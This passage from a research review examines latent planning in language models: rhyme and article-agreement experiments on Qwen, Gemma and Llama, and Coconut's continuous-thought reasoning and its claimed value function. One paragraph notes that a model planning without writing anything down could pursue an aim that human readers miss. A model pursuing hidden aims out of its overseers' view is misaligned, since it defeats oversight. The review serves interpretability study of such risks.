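The smaller models could often produce the correct later word but did not use it in time to choose the words before it. This is clearest in a second task, with sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where the verb depends on the result of the subtraction. Even when the researchers supplied the wrong verb, the small models still gave the right number, producing phrases like "there are 1 dog". By contrast, when the 14-billion-parameter model was given a wrong "is", it tended to write "1" whatever the correct answer was, which kept the sentence locally consistent but made the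 number wrong. When no verb was supplied, this model and the 8-billion-parameter model were always right.

To test whether the later noun drove the choice of article, Hanna and Ameisen looked for features that were active at the word "is" and represented the expected noun. In the accountant example, the "accountant" features activated others that promoted "an". Setting the noun features to zero where a model had chosen correctly made the correct "an" less likely. Multiplying them by five where a model had failed made "an" much more likely, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. Neither change had much effect in cases that called for "a", presumably because the models default to "a" regardless of the noun. As a control, they changed equal numbers of randomly chosen active features. Zeroing these occasionally did harm, but boosting them did not help.

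Hanna and Ameisen tested whether boosting the vector for "accountant" raises the score of "an" only because the vector happens to point partly in that direction, with no further computation. They repeated the changes with all other features frozen, which left only the direct route to the output. The effects were much weaker, and boosting now hurt as often as it helped, so most of the influence must have passed through other features, including those that promote the article.

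The ability varied across other tasks. Altering the features for the number 1 changed the choice of "is" much as altering the noun features changed the choice of "an". In Spanish, where the model had to choose "el" or "la" to match a coming noun, no model got more than 60% of the "la" cases right. Few noun features were active, and changing them did little. Chinese, which the Qwen models handle better, requires a measure word before many nouns, like "head" in "four head of cattle". On ten Chinese sentences, swapping in the noun features from another sentence produced the matching measure word in about 20% of cases in the smallest model and 52% in the largest. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models learn planning piecemeal, starting where it is common and reduces the loss most.

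### Is "an accountant" one unit?

One can accept all of this and still deny that it is planning. A model may have learned "an accountant" as a single expression that happens to take two tokens. Similarly, when a model writes "unplanned" as "un" and then "planned", it represents the whole word before it writes the first part, and that representation causes both parts. This would satisfy Hanna and Ameisen's two conditions, but nobody would call it planning ahead.

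They reply that the same thing happens with "there is 1 dog left", where it is much less plausible that the verb and the number form one unit. Another of their experiments, run for a different purpose, also counts against the objection. When they boosted the noun features while models continued simple children's stories, the models often wrote the noun but seldom put "a" or "an" in front of it. If the feature stood for the whole expression, the models should have written the article too.

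The number example may not show that the model planned the number, because it could work out that the answer is singular, choose "is", and settle on "1" only afterwards. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested this on Gemma3 27B in *What's the plan?*, using questions such as how many keys remain if there were 7 and 4 were lost. On that question, steering at the question mark made the model write "is" 93% of the time and the wrong answer "1" 58% of the time. When they typed "is" into the prompt instead, the model never answered "1", so the verb alone cannot explain the change in the number. The control is good, but the effect was small, since steering changed the number in at most 9% of cases across the test questions.

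The objection is therefore not a complete explanation. It is still right that the distance is short, since in all these tasks the model chooses one token to suit the next.

### What Qwen-3 does with a couplet

To study longer plans, Hanna and Ameisen used rhyme. They had the 32-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model write 985 first lines on 43 topics, then asked each of the five smaller models for a second line. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed fully about 60% of the time and matched the vowel about 80% of the time.

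When they traced how the larger models did this, they found something closer to improvisation than Lindsey and colleagues had. The models start the second line with little sign of a plan. A few words before the end, features that detect the approaching line ending become active and direct attention back to the end of the first line, where the model picks up the rhyme sound. Boosting these features made models rhyme more than two tokens early. On couplets that the models had previously rhymed, suppressing the features cut rhyming to below 20% in all but the smallest model.

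The researchers then tried to change the rhyme. At the end of the first line, they multiplied the features for the original sound by −3 and those for a different sound by 7. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, so these features influence the ending.

Hanna and Ameisen also tested whether the models chose earlier words that led towards the new rhyme. They removed the last word from the original second line and from the one the model had written while steered, then asked the model to finish each while steering it towards the new rhyme. If the earlier words in the steered line led towards the new rhyme, the model should have found a rhyming word more easily there, but it did equally well with both lines. In the two largest models, steering had changed the earlier words more than random sampling would, but the changes did not make the new rhyme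 easier to reach.

In a few couplets, however, the 14-billion model had a feature for a specific word, such as "night", that became active slightly early and helped produce a phrase like "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen boosted such features while models continued children's stories. In one story, a girl originally saw a cat "and started to follow it", but after the boost she saw a cat "in the night". Boosting a "dream" feature produced "had a recurring dream". Even in the largest model, only 10% of the outputs contained the word, stayed coherent up to it and adapted the text before it. The figure depends on a manual judgement of what counts as adaptation, but such outputs are clearly a minority.

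### Does the line prepare for the rhyme?

Maar and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion, arguing that implicit planning is universal among the 23 open models they tested, which came from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families and had 1 to 32 billion parameters. They calculated each steering vector as the average difference between lines with different rhymes, multiplied it by 1.5 and added it at a single token. In all but the weakest models, this produced the new rhyme about as often as the models had produced the original rhyme without steering.

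Maar and colleagues also tested the words in between differently from Hanna and Ameisen. They took a finished second line, such as "And stood for years, enduring every trick", deleted its last word and the entire first line, and asked the model for a last word. The model could then infer the rhyme only from the remaining words of the second line. All 23 models produced the original rhyme more often than chance, and lines written under steering gave similar results for the new rhyme.

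Hanna and Ameisen's test measures whether a steered line suits the new rhyme better than the old line does, when the model is already looking for that rhyme. Maar and colleagues' test measures whether the line alone makes the rhyme more likely than usual. A model could pass this second test by preparing only the last two or three words, since "in the" is enough to make "night" likely. It could also pass without preparing anything, by continuing the line until a rhyming word happened to fit. Maar and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence that lines and rhymes suit each other, but weaker evidence that the model was planning for the rhyme from the first word.

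Maar and colleagues' own examples suggest that much of the preparation comes late. In Gemma2 9B, steering changed "enduring every trick" to "enduring sun and rain" but left the first half of the line unchanged. They traced the change to two attention heads, separate units within a layer's attention. Replacing only these heads' outputs reproduced 59% to 93% of the steering effect in four couplets. The heads attended to the end of the first line throughout the second line, but had their effect mainly towards its end. Hanna and Ameisen saw a similar pattern in Qwen-3.

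The models in this study also seem to plan for a sound more than for a specific word. When Maar and colleagues tried to steer the models between the rhyming words "night" and "light", they changed the probability of the chosen word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B. They suggest that planning for particular words may emerge in larger models, which would fit the "rabbit" result.

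Maar and colleagues also found article effects in all 23 models. Steering a question about an elephant towards "whale" made "an" less common and "a" more common. This can be consistent with the smallest Qwen models' failure on "an", because a model can shift its probabilities in the right direction and still give the wrong answer. Unlike Hanna and Ameisen, Maar and colleagues did not freeze other features, so some of the effect may have come from their vectors directly favouring an article.

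### Where the rhyme is stored

The interpretation of steering at the end of the first line depends on which token is steered. If the researcher alters the state at the last word, "fright", the model may behave as if the line had ended in another word. It could then improvise the next line and use the altered state only when it reached the rhyme. A newline has no sound of its own, so a rhyme that depends on the state there is better evidence that the model has prepared for the rhyme in advance.

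Ma and Rui compared the two positions in 14 models by activation patching. They used five pairs of first lines that differed in the last word, such as "fright" and "fear". In one successful case, they replaced the state at "fright" with the one at "fear", and the model finished the second line with "someone would appear". The table gives the percentage of second lines that took the other rhyme when the researchers replaced the states in every layer at one token:

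| Model | Last word replaced | Newline replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1 | 7 |
| Qwen3 4B | 42 | 7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 76 | 1 |
| Gemma-3 1B | 37 | 1 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85 | 67 |
| Llama-3 1B | 59 | 2 |
| Llama-3 8B | 79 | 0 |
| Llama-3 70B | 75 | 2 |

Only Gemma-3 27B relied on the newline for the rhyme. Around layer 30 of 62, replacing the last word stops changing the rhyme and replacing the newline starts to change it. Five attention heads carry the rhyme from the last word to the newline. When Ma and Rui changed only what these heads copied from the last word, 57% of the lines took the other rhyme, compared with 63% when they replaced the entire newline state at the best single layer. These figures are rough because there were only five pairs of lines, and the success rate at that layer ranged from 40% to 90% between pairs. However, the contrast with the other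 models is too large to be due to chance in the sample.

Maar and colleagues found the same pattern by steering. All their models responded to steering at the last word, but only Gemma2 9B (which Ma and Rui did not test) and Gemma3 27B responded strongly at the newline. Gemma3 27B still planned well when they blocked attention to just the last word or just the newline, and did badly only when they blocked both.

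Size alone does not explain the difference, because Llama-3 70B is much larger than the two models that use the newline. Nobody has yet found what in the design or training of the Gemma models explains it.

*Planning or Improvisation?* adds evidence from models of 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Éric Jacopin injected rhyme-word features at the newline and let the models write the whole line. In one set of runs, the injected word became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples and had no effect on the rhyme. Replacing the entire state at the newline changed the rhyme in only 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 that changed without it. This is expected from Ma and Rui's finding that models of this size get the rhyme from the last word. Jacopin also found his features by searching for units that directly promote rhyming words, so he may have missed features that represent a plan. He presents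 his result as a limit on where Lindsey and colleagues' finding applies and does not dispute that finding for Claude.

### How far these plans reach

The agreement tasks involve a plan for the token after next. In couplets, most open models seem to prepare for the rhyme only in the last few words, if at all. The strongest case, in Claude 3.5 Haiku, is a plan for one line of verse. None of these experiments found a plan for a paragraph, or for a plot twist like the one involving the double agent in Bachmann and Nagarajan's story.

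It is also uncertain how much of this comes from next-token prediction. Claude 3.5 Haiku had further training after that stage, so results from it can't show what next-token prediction alone teaches. Comparisons with base models, which haven't had the later training, are more useful. Hanna and Ameisen found that the base versions of Qwen-3 were slightly better at choosing "an" than the finished versions, but that only the finished versions became reliable at choosing "is" after a subtraction. Maar and colleagues found signs of rhyme planning in base models, and generally stronger signs after instruction training. Next-token prediction is apparently enough to teach a model to anticipate a noun or a rhyme, and later training can strengthen that tendency.

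The pun about spies and sneakers requires the same skill as the carrot couplet, because the goal in both is a word. The request for a couplet already implies that the second line should rhyme, so the model only has to choose among a few endings. "Rabbit" and "habit" were active together at the newline, which is the closest any of these studies came to showing a model holding several options at once. None of the studies tested for a representation of how good each option would be, which a value function provides.

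A goal in the world would also be harder to find with these tools. Hanna and Ameisen studied latent planning partly because a model that plans without writing anything down could pursue an aim that people reading its output would miss. They saw little complex planning in Qwen-3. They could find a planned word by working backwards from a known token, but a hidden aim might never appear as a single token. A researcher would first have to find a direction in the hidden states that represents a broader action, such as refusing a request or recommending one option over another. Hanna and Ameisen think this is possible but say few researchers have tried it.

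## The Coconut experiments and their implicit value function

In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) introduced Coconut (Chain of Continuous Thought), a method that trains a language model to reason in hidden vectors before it answers. They argue that the model keeps several routes to an answer open and gradually drops the bad ones, "guided by some implicit value functions." This well-known claim means that the model can estimate how good each of its options is.

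### Replacing written steps with hidden vectors

When a language model reasons in writing, each new input contains only the token that the program picked. With a Coconut model, the program instead feeds the last hidden state straight back in as the next input. Hao and colleagues call this vector a continuous thought. The thoughts sit between two special markers, and after a fixed number of them the program adds the closing marker and the model writes text as usual. Because nothing is sampled between the markers, training can use errors in the later text to adjust the computation behind every thought. The latent lookahead method of Noci and colleagues also feeds vectors back, but it trains each one against a known later token, whereas a continuous thought has no target of its own.

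Training began with worked solutions written out in full. In the next stage, the researchers replaced the first written step with one or more continuous thoughts. Then they replaced the first two steps, then the first three, until the answer was the only part of the solution still written out. The loss covered the remaining text and excluded the question and the thoughts, so a thought only has to help the model predict that text and doesn't have to summarise the step it replaced. The researchers used one thought per step and six stages after the first for logic problems, and two thoughts per step for mathematics. The main experiments all started from a pretrained GPT-2.

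These stages also make the prediction task harder, whatever replaces the deleted text. After two stages, the true first and second steps are gone, and the model has to work out the third from the question. This is close to Bachmann and Nagarajan's "teacherless" training, except that the true steps disappear gradually.

### ProsQA and the case of Alex

Coconut's best-known results are on ProsQA, a set of logic questions that Hao and colleagues built from invented categories. One example lists 23 facts in random order and asks, "Is Tom a lempus or scrompus?" These are the facts that can be reached from Tom:

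```
Tom    → terpus, dumpus
terpus → fompus, gerpus, brimpus, lorpus
fompus → yerpus
gerpus → brimpus, lorpus
brimpus → lempus
```

In the training solution, Tom is a terpus, every terpus is a brimpus, and every brimpus is a lempus. Questions average 23 nodes, 36 edges and a shortest route of 3.8 steps. Exactly one of the two candidate answers is reachable, so guessing scores 50%. As in the path-star task, a solver cannot tell from the first step alone whether to start with "terpus" or "dumpus".

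Hao and colleagues describe one case in detail, a problem about someone called Alex. A GPT-2 trained to write out its reasoning reached a dead end and then invented a fact, "Every yumpus is a rempus". The sentence has the right form but is false, rather like the contrived resolutions that Bachmann and Nagarajan expect in stories. A Coconut model wrote a route ending at an irrelevant category when it switched to text after one continuous thought, but solved the problem when it switched after two.

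To see what the model was considering, the researchers ended the latent reasoning early and examined the probabilities of the text that would follow. After one thought, the next written step should begin with "Every" and one of Alex's immediate categories. After two thoughts, the category should be one step further on. Each name consists of several tokens, so the researchers multiplied the tokens' probabilities. If "lempus" were split into three tokens with probabilities of 0.35, 0.96 and 0.98, the name's probability would be 0.33.

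After one thought, the model gave "lempus" a probability of 0.33, the highest of the candidates. After two, it gave 0.87 to "rorpus", a child of "grimpus" on a different branch. Greedy decoding would have committed the model to "lempus", from which it could not have reached "rorpus".

Hao and colleagues interpret these probabilities as "an implicit value function estimated by the model", in which each one measures a node's potential to lead to the right answer. They compare the process to breadth-first search, which examines everything one step from the start, then everything two steps away, and so on. Over the whole test set, the model spread probability more widely among its top three candidates after the first thought than after the second. But the Alex case may be more evenly balanced than most. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, a 2026 paper on the same family of models,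 notes that the first thought generally puts most of the probability on a single candidate.

### Accuracy with and without continuous thoughts

Hao and colleagues compared Coconut with several other ways of training the same GPT-2. These are some of their results, as percentages of correct answers:

| Training | ProsQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Written chain of thought | 77.5 | 42.9 |
| Answer only | 76.7 | 16.5 |
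| Coconut | 97.0 | 34.1 |
| Coconut, final stage only | 76.1 | 14.4 |
| Same stages, fixed pause tokens instead of thoughts | 96.6 | 24.1 |
| Same stages, nothing instead of thoughts | 95.5 | 21.6 |
| Written steps removed a token at a time (iCoT) | 98.2 | 30.0 |

On ProsQA, Coconut beats written reasoning by almost 20 points and produces 14 tokens per question instead of 49. But the gain seems to come from the training stages. Models trained in stages without any continuous thoughts scored between 95.5% and 98.2%, and a Coconut model trained without the stages did no better than one trained on answers alone. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that computational capacity may not be the bottleneck on this task. The stages probably help because, like teacherless training, they hide the true earlier steps.

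The thoughts themselves help more on GSM8K, the school mathematics problems. Coconut scored ten points higher than pause tokens, and its accuracy rose as the number of thoughts per step increased from zero to one to two. Coconut still scored almost nine points lower than written reasoning. Its advantage over answering directly was smaller with larger models. Accuracy rose from 26.0% to 31.7% with Llama 3.2-3B and from 42.2% to 43.6% with Llama 3-8B. The researchers suggest that long pretraining on text makes it harder for a model to switch to reasoning in vectors.

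A model with pause tokens that answers ProsQA questions as well as Coconut may also produce the same pattern of probabilities. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*. They reproduced Coconut's accuracy, getting 98.0% on ProsQA and 35.7% on GSM8K, and its pattern of probabilities. With more thoughts, the model put more probability on nodes that lead to the answer and spread it less widely. The pause-token model, which never feeds a hidden state back in, showed the same pattern. A Coconut model trained with the stages partly mixed together showed the reverse, starting with a high probability on the right nodes and losing it with depth. So the apparent search depends more on the order of training than on the continuous thoughts.

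### Is it a policy or a value function?

Hao and colleagues measured the probability that the model would write each category next. These probabilities form a policy, by the same definition as on the map with destination G. The loss pushes each one towards how often solutions to such a question go through that category. Because the probabilities of all possible continuations sum to 1, one can rise only if others fall.

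A category's value, unlike its probability, does not depend on how many other categories also lead to the right answer. Suppose two of Alex's categories led to the answer by equally short routes, and the training solutions used each half the time. The correct probability for each would be 0.5, but the value of each would be 1, because both lead to the answer. With a third such category, the probabilities would drop to 0.33 and the values would stay at 1. If no route led to the answer, every value would be 0, but the probabilities would still sum to 1.

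The question about Tom has a less obvious example of the difference. Two steps from Tom there are four categories. If training solutions always take the shortest route, these are the correct numbers for each:

| Category | Probability of coming next in the solution | Value, if every later choice is the best one | Value, if every later choice is random |
|---|---|---|---|
| brimpus | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| gerpus | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
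| fompus | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| lorpus | 0 | 0 | 0 |

"Gerpus" leads to "lempus" through "brimpus", which takes one more step than necessary. A model that gives "gerpus" a probability near zero predicts solutions well, but it rates a longer route about the same as two dead ends. If value were defined to fall with each extra step, "gerpus" would rank below "brimpus" but still above "fompus".

The numbers for Alex are also inconsistent across the two thoughts. If every choice is optimal, a node is worth at least as much as its best child, so if "rorpus" is worth 0.87, "grimpus" must be worth at least 0.87. But after the first thought, "grimpus" had no more than 0.33, the value of the top-ranked "lempus". The numbers can't be visit probabilities under a fixed policy either, because if the only way to "rorpus" is through "grimpus", the policy can't reach "rorpus" more often than "grimpus". On either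 interpretation, the model's estimate changed between the first thought and the second.

Hao and colleagues explain such changes by arguing that nodes far from the end of the graph are harder to judge. They measured each node's height, its shortest distance to a node with no children, and compared the probabilities of nodes that could and could not lead to the answer. (The caption to the Alex example instead defines height as the longest distance.) The model's judgements were clearer and more accurate for low nodes, while high nodes got ambiguous probabilities whether they were right or wrong. Delaying the decision until the search is closer to the end should therefore help.

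The finding is good evidence that the probabilities reflect something about the target, which a purely local rule would ignore. However, it is equally consistent with a policy and a value function. A single lookup is enough to recognise a category one edge away from the named answer, and that lookup helps a next-step predictor as much as it helps a value function.

There is some basis for calling the numbers values, because the correct probability and the value are the same in many ProsQA questions. Where only one route leads to the answer, both are 1 on that route and 0 elsewhere. The graphs have 1.6 shortest routes on average, so at least 40% of them have exactly one. This makes it hard to tell from a dataset like this whether a model evaluates nodes or has learned which node comes next.

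Separating the two interpretations would take tests for which they predict different results. A researcher could add a second good route to a graph and see whether the score of the old one falls. The score would have to come from a probe that rates each node independently, since raising one output probability necessarily lowers others. If the model uses a value function, deleting the fact that every brimpus is a lempus should lower the scores of "brimpus", "gerpus" and "terpus" together, because the values of earlier nodes depend on how the route ends. Raising the internal score of "fompus" should also make the model choose it, even though the facts in the prompt have not changed. Hao and colleagues report no tests of this kind. The output probabilities can't settle the question either, because they don't determine the soft value function.

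### A search that needs no values

*Reasoning by Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed theory of how continuous thoughts could solve such questions, and that theory does not use a value function. The paper proves that a two-layer transformer can determine which of two candidates is reachable, using as many thoughts as the graph's diameter. The diameter is the largest number of steps needed to get between any two connected nodes. For written reasoning with a fixed number of layers, the number of steps in the best known guarantee grows with the square of the number of nodes. Nobody has proved that written reasoning needs that many steps, and Zhu and colleagues list this as an open problem.

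In their construction, every node has its own vector, at right angles to all the others. A sum of several such vectors still shows which nodes went into it, so one continuous thought can represent many nodes at once. This is what they mean by superposition. The first layer copies the two ends of each edge to a marker for that edge. In the second layer, the current thought attends to the edges that start from any node it contains and adds the nodes at their other ends. A last operation removes faint traces of other nodes and makes the remaining weights equal. After c steps, the thought is

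(1/√N) × (the sum of the vectors of all N nodes reachable within c steps).

For Tom, the first thought contains Tom, "terpus" and "dumpus", each with a weight of 1/√3, or 0.58. The second contains seven nodes weighted 0.38 each, and the third contains nine weighted 0.33 each. These nine now include "lempus" but not "scrompus". To answer, the model adds both candidates to the set of nodes it has found. "Lempus" then counts twice and "scrompus" once, so the model outputs "lempus".

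The dead end "dumpus" has the same weight as "terpus" in every thought. The model uses the candidate answers only in the last step, so the expansion would be the same for any other question about Tom. This is lookahead, but the model never chooses one step over another based on its outcome.

Zhu and colleagues then trained a two-layer transformer from scratch on ProsQA questions that need three or four steps. With continuous thoughts it got nearly everything right. With written reasoning the same network got about 75%, and a 12-layer network got 83%. To find out what the thoughts contained, they measured how strongly each one pointed in the direction of each node's vector. These are averages over three training runs:

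| Nodes | Thought 1 | Thought 2 | Thought 3 | Thought 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet reachable | −0.32 | −0.15 | −0.03 | −0.25 |
| Reachable so far | 3.64 | 1.45 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Reached at exactly this step | 5.20 | 2.59 | 2.02 | 2.23 |
| On the route to the answer | 6.59 | 4.85 | 5.96 | 9.35 |

Each row after the second is a subset of the row above it. The thoughts contain many reachable nodes at once, as the theory predicts, but the weights are far from equal. Nodes on the way to the answer stand out from the first thought. By the fourth thought, the node on the route is often the answer itself, which probably accounts for part of the 9.35.

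This preference is the best candidate for a value function in the Coconut experiments. It could also be a by-product of training, since at each stage the model learns to predict the next node of the supplied solution. Zhu and colleagues therefore trained a second version, Coconut-BFS, for which they picked the target node at each stage at random from all those at the right distance. A model that predicted these targets perfectly would show no preference for nodes that lead to the answer.

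Coconut-BFS was also nearly perfect on the questions, so the model does not need good intermediate steps in training to answer correctly. Zhu and colleagues add that the two versions explored in similar ways, although the intermediate training of Coconut-BFS did not direct it towards the best nodes. They do not explain the similarity. If Coconut-BFS did favour those nodes, it most likely learned to do so from the training on final answers. A score learned from outcomes would be better described as a "value" than the probabilities in the Alex case are.

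### Why training on one route keeps others open

Each training question comes with a single solution, so it is odd that the model learns to represent several routes. The sequel, *Emergence of Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025), traces this to one quantity, μ, which sets how strongly a thought attends to edges that start from the nodes it contains. In a simplified version of the network, the weight of a node after the next step is

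its old weight + μ × (the summed weights of the explored nodes with an edge to it).

If μ is zero, the thought never reaches new nodes. If μ is very large, nodes with many incoming edges get most of the weight. Suppose the thought contains four nodes with weights of 0.5. Two of them have an edge to a new node P, and only one has an edge to a new node Q. The scores of P and Q are then μ and 0.5μ, so the model assigns P a probability e^(0.5μ) times that of Q. This ratio is about 2.7 if μ is 2 and about 22,000 if μ is 20.

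Training changes μ in proportion to

d − F(μ),

where d is the number of edges from explored nodes to the next node of the solution, and F(μ) is the average of that number under the model's current predictions. As μ rises, the model favours well-connected nodes more and F(μ) rises too. Growth stops when F(μ) equals d. Unless the solution happens to go through the best-connected node, this occurs at a finite μ, and several nodes keep comparable weights. Zhu and colleagues also analysed a loss that rewards the model for naming any reachable node. Under that loss μ grows without limit.

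The model can't determine from nearby edges which node the solution visits next, and the cross-entropy loss penalizes confident wrong predictions, so it spreads weight across several candidates. The breadth of the search then comes from uncertainty about the next step, as one would expect of a policy. In this analysis, the weights depend on how many edges lead into a node, not on what lies beyond it. The paper similarly contrasts written reasoning, which has to pick one route and so needs either "global planning" or backtracking, with continuous thoughts, which can get by with "local search".

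The proof assumes that the first layer already works, uses a simpler form of attention and averages over every way of relabelling the nodes. A real two-layer model behaved much as predicted. It reached 96.2% accuracy, and the measured counterpart of μ rose, then levelled off after about 125 passes through the data. After learning to expand its first two thoughts, the model expanded the third and fourth correctly without training on them. *Emergence of Frontier Superposition* (2026) also studies how training finds the construction, and derives a condition that the original proof assumed.

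### From small graphs to mathematics problems

Coconut shows less sign of breadth-first search outside logic puzzles. Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied it on GSM8K with GPT-2 in *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* The standard model often went straight to a final answer when they cut its latent reasoning short, so they kept examples from earlier training stages in the data. This alone raised its accuracy from 34.1% to 41.1%. They then stopped the model after one to five continuous thoughts and randomly sampled 100 text completions of the solution. For comparison, they had a model with written reasoning take the same number of steps deterministically before sampling.

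| Steps before sampling | Different next steps, latent | Different next steps, written | Most common answer correct, latent | Most common answer correct, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.8 | 3.7 | 44.2% | 44.1% |
| 2 | 20.4 | 3.3 | 41.7% | 44.1% |
| 3 | 20.0 | 2.7 | 40.0% | 42.7% |
| 4 | 17.2 | 2.0 | 39.7% | 43.5% |
| 5 | 15.8 | 1.3 | 39.4% | 43.6% |

The latent model kept far more possibilities open, but their number hardly grew after the first thought and then shrank. A breadth-first search would keep adding possibilities. Cui and colleagues conclude that the model prunes candidates before it has explored them properly. This test is rather strict, since the steps of an arithmetic problem don't branch like a graph. A model that is merely unsure would also produce many different continuations.

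The answers are more informative about values. After one thought, at least one of the 100 samples was right for 82% of problems, compared with 62% for written reasoning. If the model could also identify promising candidates, the right answer should have become the most common one more often, but it didn't. With more thoughts, the latent model fell behind. Cui and colleagues suggest that a model of this size has trouble keeping many candidates and identifying the right one at the same time.

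The theory and the Alex example also concern models trained in different ways. Zhu and colleagues trained small networks from scratch, while Hao and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT-2 already trained to predict ordinary text. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (2026) found signs of superposition only in models trained from scratch. Fine-tuned models tended to find shortcuts instead. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* points out that even where the probabilities look like a tree search, as they do for Alex, Hao and colleagues did not show that the model needs that search to answer. Showing this would take experiments that remove or alter the thoughts.

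## Whether the latent reasoning steps do any work

If a Coconut model uses its continuous thoughts to search a graph, it should do worse without them. *The Illusion of Superposition?* and Aswal and colleagues tested this by making models answer straight after the question. These are some of their results, as percentages of correct answers:

| Model | Task | With thoughts | Without thoughts | Study |
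|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, fine-tuned | ProsQA | 99.0 | 99.0 | *The Illusion of Superposition?* |
| SmolLM2-135M, fine-tuned | ProsQA | 93.3 | 92.3 | *The Illusion of Superposition?* |
| GPT-2, fine-tuned | ProsQA | 98.0 | 97.8 | Aswal and colleagues |
| 2 layers, from scratch | ProsQA in symbols | 94.5 | 13.8 | *The Illusion of Superposition?* |
| 12 layers, from scratch | ProsQA in symbols | 91.2 | 34.1 | *The Illusion of Superposition?* |
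| GPT-2, fine-tuned | GSM8K | 35.7 | 7.7 | Aswal and colleagues |
| Llama 3.2-1B, fine-tuned | GSM8K | 33.2 | 12.1 | Aswal and colleagues |

The models trained from scratch, unlike the fine-tuned ones, had no earlier training on ordinary text.

### Answers that are ready before the first thought

*The Illusion of Superposition?* covers four fine-tuned models, GPT-2 and three sizes of SmolLM2 up to 1.7 billion parameters. None scored more than 1.0 point lower on ProsQA without its latent thoughts. The researchers compared the probabilities each model gave to the two candidate answers, so badly formed output could not count as a wrong answer. The thoughts may still matter for a few questions, since GPT-2 got 17 of 500 right with them and wrong without them.

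The researchers also converted the hidden state at each thought into probabilities for the categories in the graph. For the question about Tom, a search should make "terpus" the most probable category first, then "brimpus", then the answer, "lempus". A GPT-2 that wrote out its reasoning showed this kind of progression, with the next correct category ranked highest until the final step. In the Coconut model, the final answer was ranked highest before the first thought and remained so throughout.

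*Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* reports a similar result for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2-1B. The researchers stopped the latent reasoning after zero to five of its six steps, and the models nearly always gave the same answers to ProsQA questions as they did after all six. Models that reasoned in written text needed between 47% and 98% of their reasoning tokens before their answers stopped changing, depending on the model and task.

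To separate the effect of the thoughts from the effect of the training data, the experimenters then trained each model to answer directly, after written reasoning, or after continuous thoughts. With Coconut's method, direct answers to ProsQA questions were exactly as accurate as answers after continuous thoughts, for both GPT-2 and Llama. Hao and colleagues' GPT-2 had scored only 76.7% when trained on answers alone. So training on the reasoning steps helps a great deal, but the model can use what it has learned without producing continuous thoughts.

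This changes how to interpret the case of Alex, in which a Coconut model went wrong after one thought and succeeded after two. Hao and colleagues had made the model continue with written steps, which it could do because most of its training stages mixed thoughts with text. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* suggests that the model would have answered correctly if they had asked for the answer straight away. Nobody seems to have tried this on Alex's question, but the results for ProsQA as a whole make a correct answer likely. The probabilities that looked like a search tree describe how the model would continue a written solution, which it may not need in order to answer.

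The same paper argues that the candidate leading after the first thought is usually the final answer, so the narrowing Hao and colleagues observed is early commitment, not pruning. That can't be true of the Alex example, where the leading category after one thought, "lempus", was on a different branch from the one the model later favoured.

### Is it a shortcut?

According to several of these studies, the fine-tuned models take a shortcut on ProsQA. This could mean two quite different things. One is that the models might exploit an accident in how the puzzles are made. For example, if the wrong candidate usually belongs to a cluster of categories with few links to Tom's, a model could pick the right one without following any route. Cui and colleagues lean towards this kind of explanation, citing ProsQA's simple logic and repetitive patterns, but they do not identify a cue that the models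 use.

Alternatively, the model might do a real search while it reads the question. It could start from "lempus", find that "brimpus" leads there, and work back to Tom. Frydenlund's constructions for the path-star task show that a transformer can follow a long path in a few layers by joining short pieces of it, and GPT-2 has 12 layers. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* leaves this possibility open too. Puzzles in which both candidates had equally many links to the starting category would help distinguish the two explanations.

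If the model does search while it processes its input, it looks ahead at that stage rather than during the latent reasoning steps, and it probably learned to do so from the staged training.

### Corrupting and exchanging thoughts

A model may use its thoughts when they are present even if it can do without them, because networks often have more than one way to compute the same thing. Removing the thoughts therefore shows only whether the model needs them. To test whether it uses them, other experiments keep the thoughts and change their contents.

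Cui and colleagues added random noise, more than 100 times as large as a typical thought, at the end of the latent reasoning, just before the model answered. On ProsQA, GPT-2 fell from 97.8% to 89.0%, and Llama 3.2-1B stayed at 99.4%. On GSM8K, GPT-2 fell from 34.1% to 3.8% and Llama from 37.0% to 20.6%. When they did the same to the last token of a written solution, accuracy fell to almost zero on both tasks. They take this as a sign that models rely much more on written reasoning, but the comparison is not very informative. Guessing scores 50% on ProsQA, so a score near zero means that the noise stopped the model from producing a usable answer at all.

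In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) used a gentler method on larger models. They fine-tuned four chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on logic puzzles, then gave them questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Before each model answered a question, they replaced its reasoning with reasoning it had produced for a different one.

| Model | Written reasoning: accuracy before → after | Answers changed | Thoughts: accuracy before → after | Answers changed |
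|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62.8 → 43.4 | 52.8% | 60.9 → 61.0 | 17.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 75.2 → 25.3 | 73.1% | 39.7 → 40.6 | 7.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2 → 37.3 | 62.3% | 71.3 → 69.9 | 11.4% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5 → 23.7 | 74.9% | 74.4 → 71.0 | 23.1% |

The thoughts had some influence, since 8% to 23% of answers changed. But the changes did little harm, so thoughts about the right question were hardly more useful than thoughts about the wrong one. However, the test may be a poor way to detect search, because many MMLU questions depend on remembering a fact and the models had learned to use thoughts only on logic puzzles.

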